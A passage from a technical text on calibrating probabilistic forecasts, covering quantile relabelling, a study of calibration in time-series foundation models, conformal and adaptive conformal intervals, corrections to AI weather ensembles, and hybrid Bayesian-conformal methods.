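| GARCH | 2.1% / 1.2% | 0.2% / 0.0% | 2.7% / 1.8% |

Training residuals did better in 11 of the 12 comparisons, and generating the forecasts took only about 1/200 of the time.

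This result probably does not extend to short series or large networks. With 312 months of data and 15 fitted coefficients, training errors are only about 5% too small, whereas those of Chatfield's neural networks were about half the right size. The sample of training residuals was also larger, by 72 errors per series.

The study does not test intervals built from errors at each horizon. Both versions used only one-step errors and widened the longer forecasts with each model's own formula, which for ARIMA leaves out uncertainty about the coefficients. The scores also do not show whether coverage improved. In the Gaussian case, correcting a spread that is 39% too small improves the CRPS by about 4.6%, but so does correcting one that is 48% too large. Quantile regression can also move the centre of the forecast, so some of its gain may come from better point forecasts.

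### Relabelling the quantiles

If a model already outputs quantiles, a forecaster can keep the values and correct their labels by measuring what share of held-out outcomes fell below each predicted quantile. If 18% fell below the "10% quantile", the forecaster relabels that value as the 18% quantile.

Isotonic recalibration uses these observed shares directly and requires only that the new labels never decrease as the old ones increase. Platt scaling fits a smooth curve with two parameters, a and b:

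logit(new label) = a × logit(old label) + b

where logit(p) is log(p/(1 − p)).

Relabelling cannot create quantiles that the model does not output. Suppose errors are Gaussian and the model predicts half the correct spread. Its 80% interval then covers only 48% of outcomes. If the model outputs only the nine deciles, this is the widest interval available, even after relabelling. A true 80% interval would need the model's 0.5% and 99.5% quantiles.

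### The study of 14 foundation models

The November 2026 study *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* evaluated 14 pretrained models on 55 dataset configurations from areas such as energy, traffic, finance and health, without further training on them. It tested relabelling on the 42 configurations with at least 50 forecast windows. The researchers fitted one map for each model and dataset, generally on the earliest 20% of windows, and tested it on the later ones.

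They measured the pooled and horizon-by-horizon errors, and also whether coverage depends on the predicted value. For example, the outcome should fall below the 10% quantile 10% of the time both when that quantile is high and when it is low.

| Calibration error | Average change after isotonic relabelling |
|---|---|
| Pooled over horizons | −37% |
| Horizon by horizon | −19% |
| Horizon by horizon, given the predicted value | −15% |
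| Gap between the first two measures | +24% |

The gap measures how much errors at different horizons cancel when pooled. It grew because relabelling reduced the pooled error much more than it reduced the differences between horizons.

The correction reduced pooled error by 58% for Sundial, whose 80% intervals covered only 40% of outcomes, and by between 9% and 20% for five Moirai models. The horizon-by-horizon error improved for 62% of the model-dataset combinations. The average error at the worst horizon rose slightly for four of the 14 models.

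Choosing the calibration windows at random reduced the pooled error by 67%, compared with 37% when the windows came only from the past. The difference is probably due to change over time, since random windows include data from the test period. A forecaster has only past windows, so 37% is the realistic figure.

Platt scaling and a smoothing method gave similar results to isotonic relabelling because all three estimate the same observed shares, but they differed in the tails. In a separate test with four models, the researchers fitted the maps on the nine deciles and applied them to the 1% quantile. The average coverage error there was 7.7 percentage points without correction, 10.3 with isotonic relabelling and 3.9 with Platt scaling.

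### Why one relabelling cannot fix every horizon

The study also proves that no single map can push the horizon-by-horizon error below half of the original gap. The proof considers one quantile at a time:

1. Call coverage the share of outcomes below the quantile. Add up the excess coverage at horizons where it is too high, and the shortfall at horizons where it is too low.
2. When errors are pooled, the smaller total cancels an equal amount of the larger one. The gap is therefore twice the smaller total, divided by the number of horizons.
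3. A single map moves the quantile in the same direction at every horizon. Moving it up cannot reduce any excess, and moving it down cannot reduce any shortfall.
4. So at least the smaller total remains, which is half the gap after dividing by the number of horizons.

In the earlier example, the model's spread is 1.28 times the right size one day ahead and 0.81 times the right size ten days ahead. About 5% of outcomes fall below its 10% quantile at one day and about 15% at ten days. The pooled share is 10%, so pooled relabelling changes nothing. The average error is 5 percentage points, and the theorem's lower limit is 2.5. The best single map reduces the average error only to 3.9 points, by making the ten-day quantile exact and the one-day error worse.

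In the study, the Moirai-Small model's forecasts of hourly traffic speeds in Seattle had a pooled error of only 0.008, but their coverage was wrong by up to 38 percentage points at some hours of the day. Relabelling raised the horizon-by-horizon error on later windows from 0.105 to 0.117.

Fitting a separate map for each horizon avoids the theorem's limit, but leaves fewer outcomes to fit each map. It also wouldn't remove errors that depend on the predicted value. When Moirai-Small predicted high air pollution, 27% of outcomes fell below its 10% quantile, compared with only 2% for its lowest predictions. The study found this pattern in several models and datasets. The forecasts were too extreme in both directions, and the errors largely cancelled out on average.

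### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns past errors into an interval with a coverage guarantee. In the simplest version, the forecaster fits a model and sorts the sizes of its errors on k held-out cases. If the new error is exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that every ordering is equally likely, it has the same chance of taking any of the k + 1 places in the ranking. The probability that it is no larger than the jth smallest past error is therefore at least j/(k + 1).

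For a 95% interval, the forecaster sorts the k past errors from smallest to largest in absolute size, takes the one at position 0.95(k + 1), rounded up, and adds it to and subtracts it from the forecast. The guarantee holds for any model, however bad, and any shape of error distribution. With 19 past errors, the 95% interval uses the largest one. With fewer, the method can't give a finite 95% interval.

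Time series usually violate exchangeability because errors come in runs and their size changes over time. If errors were Gaussian and their standard deviation doubled after calibration, a 95% interval would cover only 67% of outcomes. *A Survey of Post-Training in Time Series Foundation Models* (Xie, Odonnat et al., 2026) makes the same objection to conformal intervals for these models. The survey also notes that pretrained models need no training on the new series, which leaves more of its history for calibration.

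Even with exchangeable errors, the guarantee holds only on average over all cases, so an interval of constant width can be too wide on quiet days and too narrow on volatile ones. A common remedy is to divide each error by the model's predicted spread before ranking.

Adaptive conformal methods drop exchangeability and adjust the interval as outcomes arrive. One version adds a padding c to both ends of the model's interval and updates it after each outcome:

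new c = latest c + η(miss − α)

Here miss is 1 if the outcome fell outside the interval and 0 otherwise, α is the target miss rate, and η sets the speed of adjustment. For a 90% interval, a miss widens the padding by 0.9η and a hit narrows it by 0.1η, so one miss offsets nine hits. Adding up T updates gives

actual miss rate = α + (last c − first c)/(ηT)

If the padding stays within fixed limits, the last term shrinks to zero and the miss rate approaches its target, even if the series changes.

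This coverage is only a long-run average, so an interval that is infinitely wide on 19 days and empty on the twentieth also covers 95%. Xie and colleagues noted that adaptive methods had not yet been tested on time-series foundation models, and neither had a method that builds joint regions for whole paths.

### Correcting AI weather ensembles

Weather suits adaptive methods because outcomes arrive daily. *Rigorous uncertainty quantification of probabilistic AI weather forecasts with conformal prediction* (June 2026) corrected forecasts of near-surface temperature and 12-hour precipitation from three leading ensemble systems, GenCast, NeuralGCM and AIFS-ENS. The tests covered 2022 to 2024, at lead times of one to 15 days. Each place, variable, lead time and coverage level had its own correction. The corrections adjusted the quantile level instead of adding degrees or millimetres, so one step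 size could work in every climate.

An update can use only past outcomes. The outcome of a five-day forecast is known five days later, so it can affect only forecasts issued from then on.

The original intervals were usually too narrow. The conformal correction brought average coverage at every lead time to within one percentage point of the target after a few days and within 0.1 points after about a month. An older method, which fits a distribution whose centre and width depend on the ensemble, generally improved calibration but did not come as close to the target. The conformal correction hardly changed the CRPS and generally improved the spread-skill ratio.

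Part of the original shortfall came from ensemble size. AIFS-ENS had 25 members in this study, and with the usual interpolation between members, the 90% interval of a perfect ensemble of that size covers only about 83% of outcomes.

The correction worked less well on days when the outcome was above the 95th percentile for that place and date. Coverage improved for extreme temperatures but remained too low, and for extreme precipitation it hardly changed. This test is too strict, because it selects days by their outcome. If a perfectly calibrated Gaussian forecast explains half the variance of the weather, its 90% intervals contain the outcome on 90% of all days but on only about 60% of the days in the top 5%. A fairer test would select the days on which the forecast gave a high chance of extreme weather.

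The method pads both ends of an interval equally, so it can't correct bias. It also treats each place separately, so it loses the relationships between places. A grid operator could get a good interval for each city and still not know how likely the cities are to all be hot at once.

### When past outcomes run out

Every method in this section needs past outcomes, and there are few at long horizons. The Bayesian method needs a model that still holds that far ahead. In the wandering-drift example, a firm with 200 months of sales data that forecasts 50 months ahead has at most four non-overlapping 50-month periods to check its forecasts against. It has to choose between correcting the spread from those few outcomes and relying on the drift model to hold for 50 months.

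Fitting each forecast to the latest 50 months leaves three separate past errors at that horizon. A conformal interval from three errors can guarantee at most 75% coverage. Guaranteeing 95% would take 19 errors, or about 83 years of data. If the errors are assumed to be Gaussian with mean zero, three are enough for a 95% interval, using Student's t-distribution with a multiplier of 3.18.

| 95% interval, 50 months ahead | Average half-width (in units of σ) | Coverage |
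|---|---|---|
| Plug-in forecast, constant drift | 14 | 43% |
| Bayesian forecast, constant drift | 15 | 48% |
| Three past errors, Gaussian assumption | 51 | 95% |
| Bayesian forecast, drift changes at a known rate | 33 | 95% |

An interval built from past errors has the right coverage and doesn't require knowing how the drift behaves, but it is more than 50% wider than the best Bayesian interval. The Bayesian model with constant drift gives a much narrower interval, but the outcome falls outside it half the time.

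The best Bayesian forecast assumes that the firm knows how fast the drift changes. In practice, the firm would have to estimate this rate, and the width of the interval depends heavily on it. The firm has to base the width either on a few noisy forecast errors or on an assumption about the rate that it can barely test.

Adaptive methods also have this problem. At a horizon of 50 months, the first update comes more than four years after the first forecast. A sudden change in the business would not affect the padding until those forecasts could be checked against actual results.

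### Combining the methods

A hybrid method uses a model to determine how uncertainty grows with the forecast horizon, and uses past errors to correct the overall size of that uncertainty. Castle and colleagues built their M4 intervals this way.

The choice of model still matters after the correction. Suppose the firm fits each forecast to 50 months of data and has enough past errors to measure the right spread ten months ahead but not 50. It calculates the factor that corrects each model's spread at ten months and applies it at 50.

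| Model, constant drift | Factor from ten-month errors | Coverage at 50 months before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plug-in | 1.30 | 57% | 70% |
| Bayesian | 1.19 | 74% | 82% |

The Bayesian forecast does better after correction because it already includes the error in the estimated drift, which grows faster than the noise. It still falls short of 95% because the model leaves out changes in the drift, whose effect grows even faster.

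At short horizons, a hybrid method can add conformal padding to the quantiles of a posterior predictive distribution. The posterior makes the interval wider where the parameters are less certain, and the padding corrects average coverage if the model is wrong. The conformal guarantee holds even if the prior is poor, but it still requires exchangeable errors or a long run of outcomes.
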